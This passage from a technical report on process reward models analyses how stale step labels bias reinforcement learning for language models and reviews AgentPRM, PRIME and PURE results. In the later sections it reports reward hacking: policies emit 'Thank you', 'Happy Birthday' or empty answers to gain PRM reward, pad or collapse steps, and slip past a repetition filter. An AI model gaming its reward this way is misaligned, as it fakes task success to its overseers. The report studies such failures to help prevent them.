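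The error in an advantage is the staleness after the step minus the staleness before it. For A that is −0.05 + 0.325 = +0.275, which is the difference between the old advantage of +0.15 and the new one of −0.125. If both branches had improved by the same amount, say to 0.80 and 0.50, the value before the step would have risen equally, and the advantages would still be +0.15 and −0.15. The order flips when B's value rises more than A's by a margin larger than the original gap. Here the gap was 0.30, and B's value rose by 0.55 more than A's.

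Training can raise the probability of success by different amounts after two steps without changing their order. If it multiplies the odds of success by four after both steps, the probability rises to 0.86 for A and 0.63 for B. This is an increasing transformation of the kind that Park and colleagues describe, so A still ranks above B, but their advantages shrink to about +0.11 and −0.11.

Training also changes how often the policy writes each step, which changes the value before the step even if the values after A and B stay the same. Suppose the current policy writes B nine times out of ten. The value before the step is then 0.875, and the advantages are −0.225 for A and +0.025 for B. The step probabilities affect the size of both advantages, but whether A or B is better depends only on the values after them.

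Pinsker's inequality also gives the minimum policy change needed to produce a given shift. A shift of 0.60 after B requires a KL of at least 2 × 0.60² = 0.72 nats between the old and new completions of that prefix. For the shift after A, the minimum is 0.005 nats. So the ranking of two steps can reverse only if their values were already close or the policy has changed substantially at one of the prefixes. Steps whose values differ by only 0.05 can change places at a KL of less than 0.002 nats.

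In real training, a policy improves unevenly across problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a model's average single-try success rate on its training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell. A problem's chance of being solved at least once in 256 tries rises and falls with its chance of being solved in one, so the policy must have got worse at some problems even as it got better overall.

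Choudhury reports results on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, by type of task. In the first round of training, the policy's overall success rate rose from 64.9 to 73.9 per cent. Success on "look" tasks rose from 66.7 to 100 per cent, on "cool" tasks it stayed at 71.4, and on "pick" tasks it fell from 62.5 to 58.3. In the second round, success on "cool" tasks rose to 100 per cent. Each type has only about twenty games, so the fall on "pick" tasks is a single game, but the large gains in different rounds are hard to attribute to chance.

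Both sets of results describe success from the start of a task. They make reversals between steps more plausible but don't demonstrate any, because a policy could improve by very different amounts on two problems and still improve evenly across the steps within each.

### Measuring the two changes separately

A practitioner who has kept the labelling policy can measure both changes directly. The check needs two sets of prefixes: old ones from the solutions that supplied the step labels, and new ones cut from solutions by the current policy. Both policies then complete every prefix in both sets, and the PRM scores them all. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

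| | PRM score | Success rate, labelling policy | Success rate, current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prefixes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| New prefixes | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Staleness is the difference between the two policies' success rates on the same prefixes, which doesn't depend on the PRM. It is −0.12 in both rows. Approximation error is the difference between the PRM's score and the labelling policy's success rate. It is 0.01 on the old prefixes and 0.08 on the new ones, so the PRM estimates that success rate well on familiar prefixes and less well on those the current policy generates.

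The PRM's score of 0.74 on the new prefixes is close to the current policy's success rate of 0.78 only because an overestimate of 0.08 and a staleness of −0.12 largely cancel out, and there is no reason to expect that to continue. Someone who had only the current policy would see the close match and conclude that the PRM was working well. Comparing the labelling policy on old prefixes with the current policy on new ones would be just as misleading. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.78, which looks like a staleness of −0.28, but 0.16 of the rise comes from better prefixes, from which the labelling policy would also have succeeded more often.

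The old prefixes should come from solutions that the developer held back from the PRM's training, because otherwise the approximation error will look too small. Sampling temperature and the token limit affect the chance of success, so they should be the same for both policies and match the settings used for the labels. If the PRM was trained on hard labels from eight rollouts, it should be compared with hard labels that also come from eight rollouts. With sixteen rollouts, one can split them into two groups of eight and record whether any rollout in each group succeeded.

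With 200 prefixes and 16 rollouts per policy, the check measures the average staleness in one row quite precisely. A success rate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of at most 0.125, when the value is 0.5. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most 0.177, and averaging over 200 prefixes divides that by √200:

0.177 / 14.1 ≈ 0.0125

An average shift of 0.03 would therefore stand out from the rollout noise. The check takes 12,800 completions, far fewer than the millions used to produce a large set of step labels. *ExTra* (2026) used a similar number, 9,600 continuations (16 from each of 600 prefixes), to test whether a model's uncertainty about its next token identifies promising partial solutions.

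The figure of 0.0125 covers only the randomness of the rollouts. Generalizing to all prefixes of the kind sampled also requires allowing for real differences in how far their values moved. The spread of the 200 measured differences includes both sources of variation. The values of prefixes from the same problem tend to move together, so it is safer to take one prefix per problem or to resample whole problems when computing the error.

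Sampling noise can make a single prefix's value seem to change even when the policy hasn't. Suppose the policy stays the same and every prefix has a value of 0.5. Two sets of 16 rollouts from the same prefix will still give estimates that differ by 0.25 or more about 22 per cent of the time, so about 43 of 200 prefixes would seem to have changed by that much.

Selecting prefixes by their old labels can also mislead. A prefix with a value of 0.8 has a 17 per cent chance of getting a label of 1 from eight rollouts. Rolling out the prefixes labelled 1 again will therefore give a lower success rate, even with the same policy. This is why the check also includes fresh rollouts from the labelling policy.

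Labels can drift even when their average shift is near zero, because large rises and falls can cancel, and uneven movement is the kind that reverses rankings. The average squared difference detects this drift, but sampling noise inflates it. In the example where nothing changed, the square root of that average would be 0.18. Subtracting p(1 − p)/(N − 1) for each of the two policies from each squared difference corrects for the noise, where p is the policy's observed success rate and N is its number of rollouts. The average of the corrected values estimates the average squared staleness.

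The most direct test for reversals compares pairs of steps that follow the same prefix. A single pair is barely enough, since in the example with A and B the gap between the steps changes by 0.55, and the standard error of that change is 0.22 with 16 rollouts per policy from each step. Another option is to rank the prefixes within each problem and compare the two policies' rankings. *ExTra* uses rankings within problems as its main measure because a ranking of all prefixes mostly reflects which problems are hard. Even two identical policies would not agree perfectly on such noisy estimates, so comparing two separate batches of rollouts from the labelling policy shows how much agreement to expect.

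No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken mid-solution prefixes labelled before reinforcement learning and rolled them out again with a later checkpoint to measure how far their values moved. Qiao and colleagues used a second policy, but it was a separate model, not a later version of the one that supplied the labels. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut responses at fixed points at several stages of training and estimated the values there by rollouts, as a reference for judging a critic. This gives the current policy's success rate on new prefixes, which is one of the four success rates the check requires.

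*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) comes closest to a repeated measurement. Every 40 training steps, the researchers drew eight rollouts from each problem in a validation set and compared the success rates with a value estimator's predictions. The estimator's error stayed stable throughout. But the rollouts started from the beginning of each problem, and the estimator was updated during training. The result therefore shows that an updated estimator can keep up with the policy, but not how much accuracy a fixed one would have lost.

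Training may already produce part of the missing measurement. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) has the current policy continue saved prefixes to give it starting points of suitable difficulty. A developer could also keep the labelling policy's success rates on those prefixes, measured on rollouts that weren't used to choose the prefixes. Subtracting the current policy's rates from these would directly measure how stale the labels are.

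## When does an outdated value mislead training, and when is it harmless?

The harm from an outdated value depends on where the trainer uses it in the update. An error of 0.60 can add only noise in one place, while a much smaller error elsewhere can make the policy worse.

Let f(s) be the outdated value of a prefix s, and let e(s) = f(s) − V^π(s) be its error relative to the current policy's value. If f is the labelling policy's exact value, e(s) is the staleness. If f is a PRM's score, e(s) also includes the PRM's approximation error, but the algebra below is the same. The checker supplies the outcome of a completed solution, so e is zero there.

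The sum 1·2 + 2·3 + ... + 20·21 will serve as the example again. The policy starts half the time with step A (multiply everything out) and half the time with step B (use the formulas). The outdated values are 0.60 after A, 0.30 after B and 0.45 before the step. The current ones are 0.65, 0.90 and 0.775. Suppose training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of writing B. Raising it by a small amount raises log π(B) by 0.5 times that amount and lowers log π(A) by the same, so the expected update is

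0.25 × (average weight on B − average weight on A)

The weight is what the trainer uses in place of the advantage in the policy gradient. The true advantages are +0.125 for B and −0.125 for A, a gap of +0.25, so the update should make B more probable.

### As a baseline

The safest use of an outdated value is as a baseline. The trainer lets the current policy finish the solution, takes the outcome reward R, and weights each step by R − f(s). The part of the expected update that contains f vanishes, since the step probabilities sum to 1:

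f(s) · Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = f(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = f(s) · ∇1 = 0

In the example, the average weights are 0.65 − 0.45 = +0.20 on A and 0.90 − 0.45 = +0.45 on B. B's weight is still 0.25 higher than A's, although the positive weight on A looks wrong.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the baseline can be any function of what came before the step. It can't depend on the step itself, so the PRM's score for the prefix ending in step a is not a valid baseline for a.

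An outdated baseline adds variance to the update. In the example, the average squared weight is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174 with the current value as baseline. The outdated value adds 0.325², raising the average to 0.28, and with no baseline it is 0.775. To estimate the update equally precisely, a trainer would need about 1.7 times as many solutions with the outdated baseline as with the current one, and 4.8 times as many with none.

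An outdated baseline can also be worse than no baseline. In this example, where both steps are equally likely, a baseline reduces the noise only if it is below twice the current value. At a prefix now worth 0.1, a baseline of 0.5 raises the average squared weight to 0.25, from 0.10 without a baseline. Since training usually raises values, outdated baselines are more often too low than too high, and in this example a baseline that is too low but still above zero always reduces the noise.

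In PPO, the cancellation is exact for the first update on a batch. Later updates can depart from it slightly, because clipping drops some samples whose probabilities have already moved far enough, and the baseline terms of the remaining samples no longer have to cancel.

### In a one-step advantage

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for the noisy outcome can weight a step by the change in value across it, f(s + a) − f(s). Substituting f = V^π + e gives

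f(s + a) − f(s) = A^π(s, a) + e(s + a) − e(s)

The error in the value before the step, e(s), depends only on the prefix, so it drops out of the expected update, just as a baseline does. The error in the value after the step, e(s + a), biases the update unless it is the same for every step the policy might write at s.

In the example, the outdated weights are +0.15 on A and −0.15 on B. The gap (B minus A) is −0.30 instead of +0.25, so training makes A more probable. If nothing else changes and training continues until the policy always writes A, its success rate falls from 0.775 to 0.65. More samples would reduce the noise in the updates but would not correct their direction. Schulman and Moritz write that high variance requires more data, but that a biased gradient may lead to a solution that isn't a local optimum even with unlimited data.

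The algebra also shows that the values after the step are the ones worth refreshing. If the trainer measures the current value before the step, 0.775, but keeps the outdated values after it, the weights become −0.175 and −0.475, and the gap is still −0.30. If the trainer refreshes the two values after the step and keeps the old 0.45 before it, the weights are +0.20 and +0.45, and the gap is +0.25, which is correct.

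Schulman and colleagues state that the one-step estimate is unbiased only if the value function is exactly the current policy's. In text generation the requirement is a little weaker, because an error that is the same after every possible step cancels out.

### Between the two: generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation, from the same paper, covers the range between the one-step change and the full return. Let δ_t = f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t) be the change across one step, with the outcome reward standing in for f on the completed solution. The estimate adds up the present change and the later ones, each counting less than the one before:

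Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + ...

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. (The method also has a discount γ on later rewards, here set to 1.) At λ = 0 only the one-step change remains. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − f(s_t), the return minus a baseline. Substituting f = V^π + e shows what an outdated value adds to the estimate:

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) · [ e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + ... ]

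The term −e(s_t) is harmless, again because it depends only on the prefix. The bracketed term biases the update, but its factor of 1 − λ shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1. If the error stays the same over the next k prefixes and then the solution ends, the product of the bracketed term and its factor is (1 − λ^k) times that error.

Suppose in the example that the average error stays at −0.05 after A and −0.60 after B for five prefixes, including the one immediately after the step:

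| λ | Share of the error that enters | Gap between B and A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.25 |

At λ = 0.95, the update has the right direction but is only half the right size. How much of the value error enters the estimate depends on what counts as an action, which in language models is usually a token. With 100 tokens left and a constant error, 1 − 0.95^100 = 0.99 of the error enters, almost as much as in the one-step estimate.

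Schulman and colleagues found that, on simulated walking robots, the best value of λ was much lower than the best value of γ. They suggest this is because lowering λ introduces far less bias than lowering γ when the value function is reasonably accurate. They kept refitting their value function during training. A frozen one becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so there is less reason to use a low λ.

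### As a potential

An outdated value can also serve as an extra reward on top of the outcome reward, which is called reward shaping. To illustrate the risk, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and rewards each transition with the change in it, γΦ(s') − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the rewards over a solution of H steps telescope, because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

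Σ_t ( Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ) = Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential of a completed solution is zero, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every solution to a given problem, so they can't change which policy is best. This holds even if Φ is inaccurate, so an outdated value doesn't change the best policy either. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the task, any other reward added to transitions, apart from simple rescaling, may change the best policy.

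This kind of shaping is equivalent to the baseline case. When the policy writes A, it receives an immediate shaping reward of 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15. The shaping rewards for the rest of the solution add up to −0.60, because the potential must return to zero by the end. The total credit to A is therefore R + 0.15 − 0.60 = R − 0.45, the same as with a baseline of 0.45.

An outdated potential can still affect how fast a policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner that estimates action values, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates instead. Outdated values therefore act as starting estimates for such a learner, and poor ones may take time to correct. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses the scores of a learned process reward model for robots as a potential and relies on the same telescoping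 argument.

The guarantee fails if the potential at the end isn't zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose the trainer leaves the PRM's score on completed solutions in the return. One policy is right 50 per cent of the time and its completed solutions score 0.3 on average, while another is right 30 per cent of the time and its completed solutions average 0.9. Apart from the constant, their returns are 0.8 and 1.2, so training would favour the worse policy. Solutions that hit the token limit need a final potential of zero for the same reason. Using the checker's result as the final potential is harmless, since that only doubles the outcome reward.

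Dropping the negative changes also stops them from cancelling the positive ones. Suppose a model makes a mistake that lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4, then corrects it, returning the score to 0.7. The two changes sum to zero, but keeping only the positive ones adds 0.3 each time the model makes and corrects such a mistake. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works out the equivalent for an agent on a grid, which can earn up to about 2.0 in total from positive changes alone, at a discount of 0.99, by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever.

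A developer may also replace the PRM during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The terms cancel only if the number subtracted on leaving a prefix equals the number added on reaching it. Scoring each solution with a single version of the PRM meets this condition.

This assumes that each step gets credit for later shaping rewards as well as its own. If the trainer credits each change only to the step that caused it, the later −0.60 doesn't count against A, and the shaping rewards don't telescope. With the outcome reward included, A then averages 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80 and B averages 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the update favours A. If the shaping term has a weight of α, B's lead over A is 0.25 − 0.30α, which is negative for any α above 0.83. This is the one-step bias again,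 reduced by the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues deliberately credit each step only with its own change, using advantages from a policy chosen for how well it separates good steps from bad ones.

### As a reward for each step

If a trainer rewards each step with the PRM's score and adds up the rewards, the policy has a new objective. Suppose a problem has a value of 0.70 before any steps are written, and the PRM scores two solutions. The 4-step solution gets 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, and its answer is right. The 10-step solution restates the problem seven times, scoring 0.70 each time, then gets 0.75 and 0.85 before ending with a wrong answer that scores 0.

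| | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, right | 3.55 | +0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10 steps, wrong | 6.50 | −0.70 | 0 |

Adding an outcome reward of 1 raises the 4-step total to 4.55, still well below 6.50. Restating a problem doesn't change the chance of solving it, so these scores could all be exactly right for the current policy. Relabelling would therefore not help.

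Stale scores alter the comparison further, even when they are all off by the same amount. If every score on an unfinished solution is 0.20 too low, the shorter solution's total falls by 0.60 and the longer one's by 1.80. The same error would not change the gap between two steps in a one-step advantage.

Current values do have some merit as summed rewards if all solutions have the same length. Let every solution have H steps. Under the current policy, the expected value of each later prefix equals the value right after step k, so subtracting the best baseline leaves an expected credit for that step of

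(H − k + 1) · A^π(s, a)

Every step gets credit of the right sign, though early steps count for more. But once the policy can choose the solution's length, the number of remaining terms depends on the step, so a step can get more credit just by leading to a longer solution.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify summing step rewards as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, where the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They note that the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps. In one of their training examples, summing made the opening planning steps more probable and the incorrect solution steps less probable, which encourages a model to plan without ever solving the problem. Training on sums collapsed almost at once in their experiments. Their PRM learned from human judgements of correctness, so its labels did not depend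 on a policy that could become outdated.

Their remedy, PURE, uses the lowest score as the return, which keeps the return within the range of a single score. The 4-step solution then has the higher return, 0.75 against 0. Outdated values can still mislead training with PURE if they change the lowest score.

### As a fixed target

Finally, a trainer can use the outdated values as the objective, making the highest-valued step at every prefix more probable until the policy always writes it. This method does not use the outcomes of the current policy's own solutions.

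This does improve on the labelling policy. A prefix's value under π0 is an average over the next steps, and the best of them must be at least as good as the average. If every step in a solution is the best one available, the value under π0 never falls:

V^π0(s_0) ≤ V^π0(s_1) ≤ ... ≤ V^π0(s_H)

The last of these is the outcome, so the new policy succeeds at least as often as π0 did. This is one round of policy improvement.

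In principle, one round could be enough for text. If a problem asks for 17 × 24, the one-line solution "The answer is 408" has a value of 1 and every other one-line answer has a value of 0, so someone with exact values for all possible steps could read off the answer. In practice, a trainer compares a few sampled steps using noisy labels or a PRM, and can't make the policy write the best continuation every time. One round therefore improves on π0's choice of some steps, after which the policy continues as it usually does.

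Suppose in the example that the target affects only the choice between A and B. Always writing A raises the labelling policy's success rate from 0.45 to 0.60 but lowers the current policy's from 0.775 to 0.65. The guarantee compares the result with the labelling policy, which already performs worse than the current policy. New rollouts from the current policy would give 0.65 for A and 0.90 for B, and maximising those values would lead to B and a success rate of 0.90.

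Policy iteration repeats this cycle of evaluating a policy and improving it. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that when the values are exact and a table holds a separate entry for each state, every round improves the policy until it reaches the optimum. When the values are approximate, evaluation errors can make the policy oscillate or get worse, even with unlimited data.

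Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, describe a version of policy iteration that uses rollouts and closely resembles step labelling. From each state in a set, the algorithm tries every action several times and follows the current policy afterwards. If one action is clearly better than the rest in a statistical test, that action becomes a training example for a new policy. The algorithm then repeats the process with rollouts from the new policy until performance stops improving. Labelling a dataset once and training on it amounts to the first pass of this loop.

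Their companion paper, *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008), explains that enough rollouts from a fixed policy make it possible to improve on that policy at any state, but that this alone doesn't produce policy iteration. Repeated rounds need a compact representation of the improved policy so that it can generate the next rollouts.

Repeated rounds take more computation, but each round may not need as many rollouts. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis found that most rollouts went to states where the actions were equally good or nearly so. They stopped sampling at a state once the best action was clear, which reduced the effort by up to a factor of ten on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill.

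Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how large a step one can safely take between evaluations. They replace the current policy π with a mixture that follows a proposed policy π' with probability α and π otherwise. What matters is the policy advantage 𝔸, the average advantage under π of the actions π' would choose, taken over the states π visits. With a discount of γ, performance changes by at least

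( α / (1 − γ) ) · ( 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) )

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of π' at any state. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

But small steps don't help if the policy advantage 𝔸 was measured under an outdated policy. In the example, "always write A" has a policy advantage of +0.15 under the labelling policy and −0.125 under the current one. Moving the current policy a fifth of the way towards "always write A" lowers the success rate from 0.775 to 0.75. Kakade and Langford estimate 𝔸 with new samples from the current policy before every update and stop if the estimate is too small. This check would have prevented the step in the example.

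They also prove a lemma that explains why the same outdated advantages can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. In the notation for text, it reads

V^π(s_0) − V^π0(s_0) = E_π( Σ_t A^π0(s_t, a_t) )

where the average is over solutions written by the current policy. The sum on the right telescopes to R − V^π0(s_0). So outdated advantages, when added to the end of the solution, measure the current policy's success rate correctly. A trainer who picks each step by its own outdated advantage leaves out what the current policy will do afterwards.

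A fixed target is therefore safest early in training. *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that one policy's action values can estimate another's performance well if the two visit similar states, as similar policies do. But small errors can accumulate. If the outdated values are within ε of the current ones at every prefix, choosing the step with the highest outdated value can lose up to 2ε in true value at each step except the last, where the checker decides. For ten steps and an ε of 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.90. The loss is zero if the errors never change which step is best.

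| Use of the outdated value | Effect of staleness | When it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline against the full return | More noise, but the same expected update | Always, apart from the noise and small effects of PPO's clipping |
| One-step advantage | Biases the choice between steps | The error is equal after every step the policy might write |
| Generalised advantage estimation | Bias from errors at later prefixes, shrinking as λ approaches 1 | λ = 1, or the errors follow the same course after every step |
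| Potential, with changes summed to the end | Same best policy, possibly slower learning | The potential is zero at the end and every intermediate term cancels |
| Change in potential, credited only to its own step | One-step bias, in proportion to the weight on the term | The error is equal after every step the policy might write |
| Raw scores, summed over steps | Distorts an objective that already favours extra steps | No general condition, and current values don't remove the reward for length |
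| Fixed target to maximise | Improves on the labelling policy, but may make the current one worse | The highest-valued step is still the best one for the current policy |

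## What happened when policies were trained against fixed and against updated step scorers?

Training a policy against a step scorer has produced results ranging from steady gains to complete collapse. When a run goes wrong, the scorer may be out of date, it may have approximation error, or the policy may be exploiting flaws in the score by writing text that scores well but doesn't solve the problem.

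In the first run with rollout-estimated labels, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO against the fixed Math-Shepherd PRM. Mistral's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. The labels helped even though they described another model's chance of success.

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the labels as the policy improved. In each of four rounds, tree search with the latest models produced new solutions, which were used to train the next policy and step scorer. The policy learned by imitating the best solutions, without reinforcement learning on the scores. Because the policy, the scorer and the data all changed between rounds, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fresh labels.

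### AgentPRM: three rounds of relabelling

Choudhury's AgentPRM used a similar cycle with reinforcement learning. Both the policy and the PRM started from Llama-3.2-3B. In each round, the current policy played the text games of ALFWorld many times, and each action's label was the average return of all the rollouts that passed through it. The policy then trained against the new PRM with online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them by their scores and makes the better one more probable. Success on unfamiliar games rose to 73.9 per cent after the first round, 85.8 per cent after the second and 88.1 per cent after the third.

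Within each round, success rose and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes the plateaus to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training distribution, and says that retraining the PRM allowed further progress. But two other runs with the first round's starting policy and PRM suggest that this PRM could have taken the policy much further. Success peaked at 82 per cent, compared with 73.9 in the first round, when half of the training situations came from an expert's games. It reached 84 per cent when an extra prompt told the policy to try different strategies while sampling. The second round, with its new PRM, reached 85.8 per cent. Much of its gain could therefore have come from reaching better situations, without fresh labels.

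The first PRM also remained good at ranking actions after the policy had changed. Using it to choose among 16 candidate actions at every turn raised the success rate of the policy that had supplied its labels from 64.9 to 67.9 per cent. It raised the success rate of the next policy, which had been trained against it, from 73.9 to 84.3 per cent. The newer policy may have generated better candidates, so the larger gain doesn't prove that the labels were still accurate.

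In a run with a PRM based on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation data kept rising while success fell from 82 to 70 per cent after 400 steps. Choudhury suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the PRM's training data, or that the PRM may have had too few rollouts to learn from. To investigate the second possibility, he trained PRMs on 10,000 and on 70,000 rollouts. Extra rollouts don't reduce staleness, so if success held up with 70,000, having too few rollouts would be the likely cause. However, he describes the process reward and success diverging only for the smaller set, and doesn't report whether they also diverged for the larger one. The larger set appears in a comparison of two loss functions, which performed about equally well. The main results don't settle the question either, because the paper gives both 10,000 and 70,000 as the number of rollouts behind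 them.

In another run with 10,000 rollouts, the policy's success rate started at 64 per cent, dropped to 32 and then climbed back. Staleness alone can't explain this drop. If the PRM had given the labelling policy's exact values, the guarantee for a fixed target would have kept success from falling below that policy's own rate, as long as training made higher-valued actions more probable in every situation. Choudhury blames noise in the PRM, which is approximation error, but an imperfect update could also have contributed.

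The guarantee doesn't show what caused the fall from 82 to 70 per cent. If that run also began at about 65 per cent, exact but outdated values could have caused the fall, just as they could lower the current policy's success in the example with steps A and B. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising. This suggests the PRMs shared an error. Staleness could be the cause, because they shared a labelling policy, but they could equally have made the same mistakes in scoring text that was new to them.

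The unstable run improved when Choudhury gave half the weight in the labels to advantages under a fixed reference policy, which he estimated from 70,000 rollouts. Success then rose steadily to 82 per cent over 700 steps. The change added data as well as a different signal, so either may have helped.

### PRIME: updating the scorer from outcomes alone

Relabelling every few hundred updates takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model. It found steps hard to define and to judge, and objected that a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking and takes extra resources to retrain. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) raised similar objections in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They estimated that rollout-based step labels require about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses. Their method, PRIME,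 avoids step labels by using an implicit PRM, which learns only from whether final answers are right.

An implicit PRM consists of two language models, one that learns (π_φ) and a reference model (π_ref). The score of a complete response y is

r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Training treats 1/(1 + e^−r) as the predicted probability that the response is correct and fits it to the outcomes with the cross-entropy loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score divides into one reward per token:

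r_t = β log( π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_<t is the text before token t. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the learning model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2 = +0.035. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, it is −0.069.

Adding the rewards up to the end of a prefix s gives a kind of value:

β log( π_φ(s) / π_ref(s) ) = β log E_ref( e^(r/β) )

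The average on the right is over the reference model's completions of s, and r is the score of the whole response. The two sides are equal because weighting each completion by the ratio of the two models' probabilities turns the average under π_ref into a sum of π_φ's completion probabilities, which is 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring completions, so the result differs from the ordinary chance of success. But the reference model still takes the place of the labelling policy, even after π_φ is updated.

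Cui and colleagues tried both the initial model and the current policy as the reference, and the training rewards were close. So it seems to have mattered little whose completions the score described. This is weak evidence, because the scorer was still being trained and could adapt to either reference, and the policy also received the outcome reward.

At each training step, PRIME samples four responses to each of 256 problems and uses the same outcomes to update both the policy and the PRM. To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues first trained a PRM on 500,000 extra examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They froze this PRM in one run and kept updating it in another. The run with the updated PRM had higher training rewards and test accuracy. A PRM that started as a copy of the initial policy and learned only during reinforcement learning did best.

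The frozen PRM was good at telling right responses from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy gradually fell, while the updated PRMs became more accurate. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in the policy's responses. They measured accuracy on complete responses, where staleness is zero, so the decline shows approximation error, possibly made worse by exploitation. A better policy's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower the accuracy of a fixed PRM even if the policy never trained against it.

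A delay of one update did no visible harm in PRIME, which normally scores each batch with the PRM from before that batch's update. When Cui and colleagues updated the PRM first and then recalculated the scores, the PRM classified the batch more accurately, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with training on outcome rewards alone. Both runs used RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the outcome-only run averaged 36.9 per cent. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 per cent as many steps. They see this as further evidence for updating the PRM, because it starts out identical to the reference model and so gives every token a reward of zero. Freezing it there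 would have left only the outcome reward. The comparison is therefore between a learned step signal and none, and it doesn't show what happens when a useful signal becomes outdated.

### PURE: collapse without a labelling policy

Training can collapse even when there is no labelling policy to go out of date. In PURE, Cheng and colleagues took a PRM trained on human labels, from the PRM800K dataset, and kept it fixed while training policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. Some runs also used a checker for a tenth of the problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, were:

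| Reward | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | |
| PRM, summed, with or without the checker | about 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| PRM, lowest score | 49.3% | Reward hacking at step 270 |
| Checker on every problem | 48.3% | Stable |
| PRM, lowest score, with the checker | 53.3% | Stable |

The trained policies' figures come from the best saved checkpoint, except in the runs that summed the PRM's scores. With the lowest score as the return, the policy reached the same accuracy on MATH500 as with the checker alone in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Summing the same PRM's scores made training collapse quickly, because a sum rewards extra reasoning steps.

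When the PRM was the sole reward, using the lowest score delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. In every such experiment, the process reward rose while the checker, whose verdicts the trainer recorded but didn't use, eventually marked far fewer answers correct. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it had no information that the response would end there. An empty answer is wrong under every policy, so the policy was exploiting a flaw in the score that staleness doesn't explain.

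A PRM with rollout-estimated labels could fail in the same way. A solution that starts with "Thank you" and then continues is about as likely to succeed as one that starts from the bare problem. A PRM that doesn't distinguish this unfinished prefix from a response that ends there would score both highly, although the checker would give the finished response a zero. Fresh rollouts would give the prefix much the same label, so they wouldn't fix the flaw.

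Cheng and colleagues also saw a policy put its entire solution into one very long step, because the baseline penalised solutions with more steps even when their total process reward was the same. The flaw was in how the advantage was calculated, so a perfect PRM would not have prevented it.

The checker's rewards, available for about 800 problems, kept the standard run stable without any change to the PRM. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct started to appear at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. A filter that set the reward for these responses to zero didn't help much, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the filter missed.

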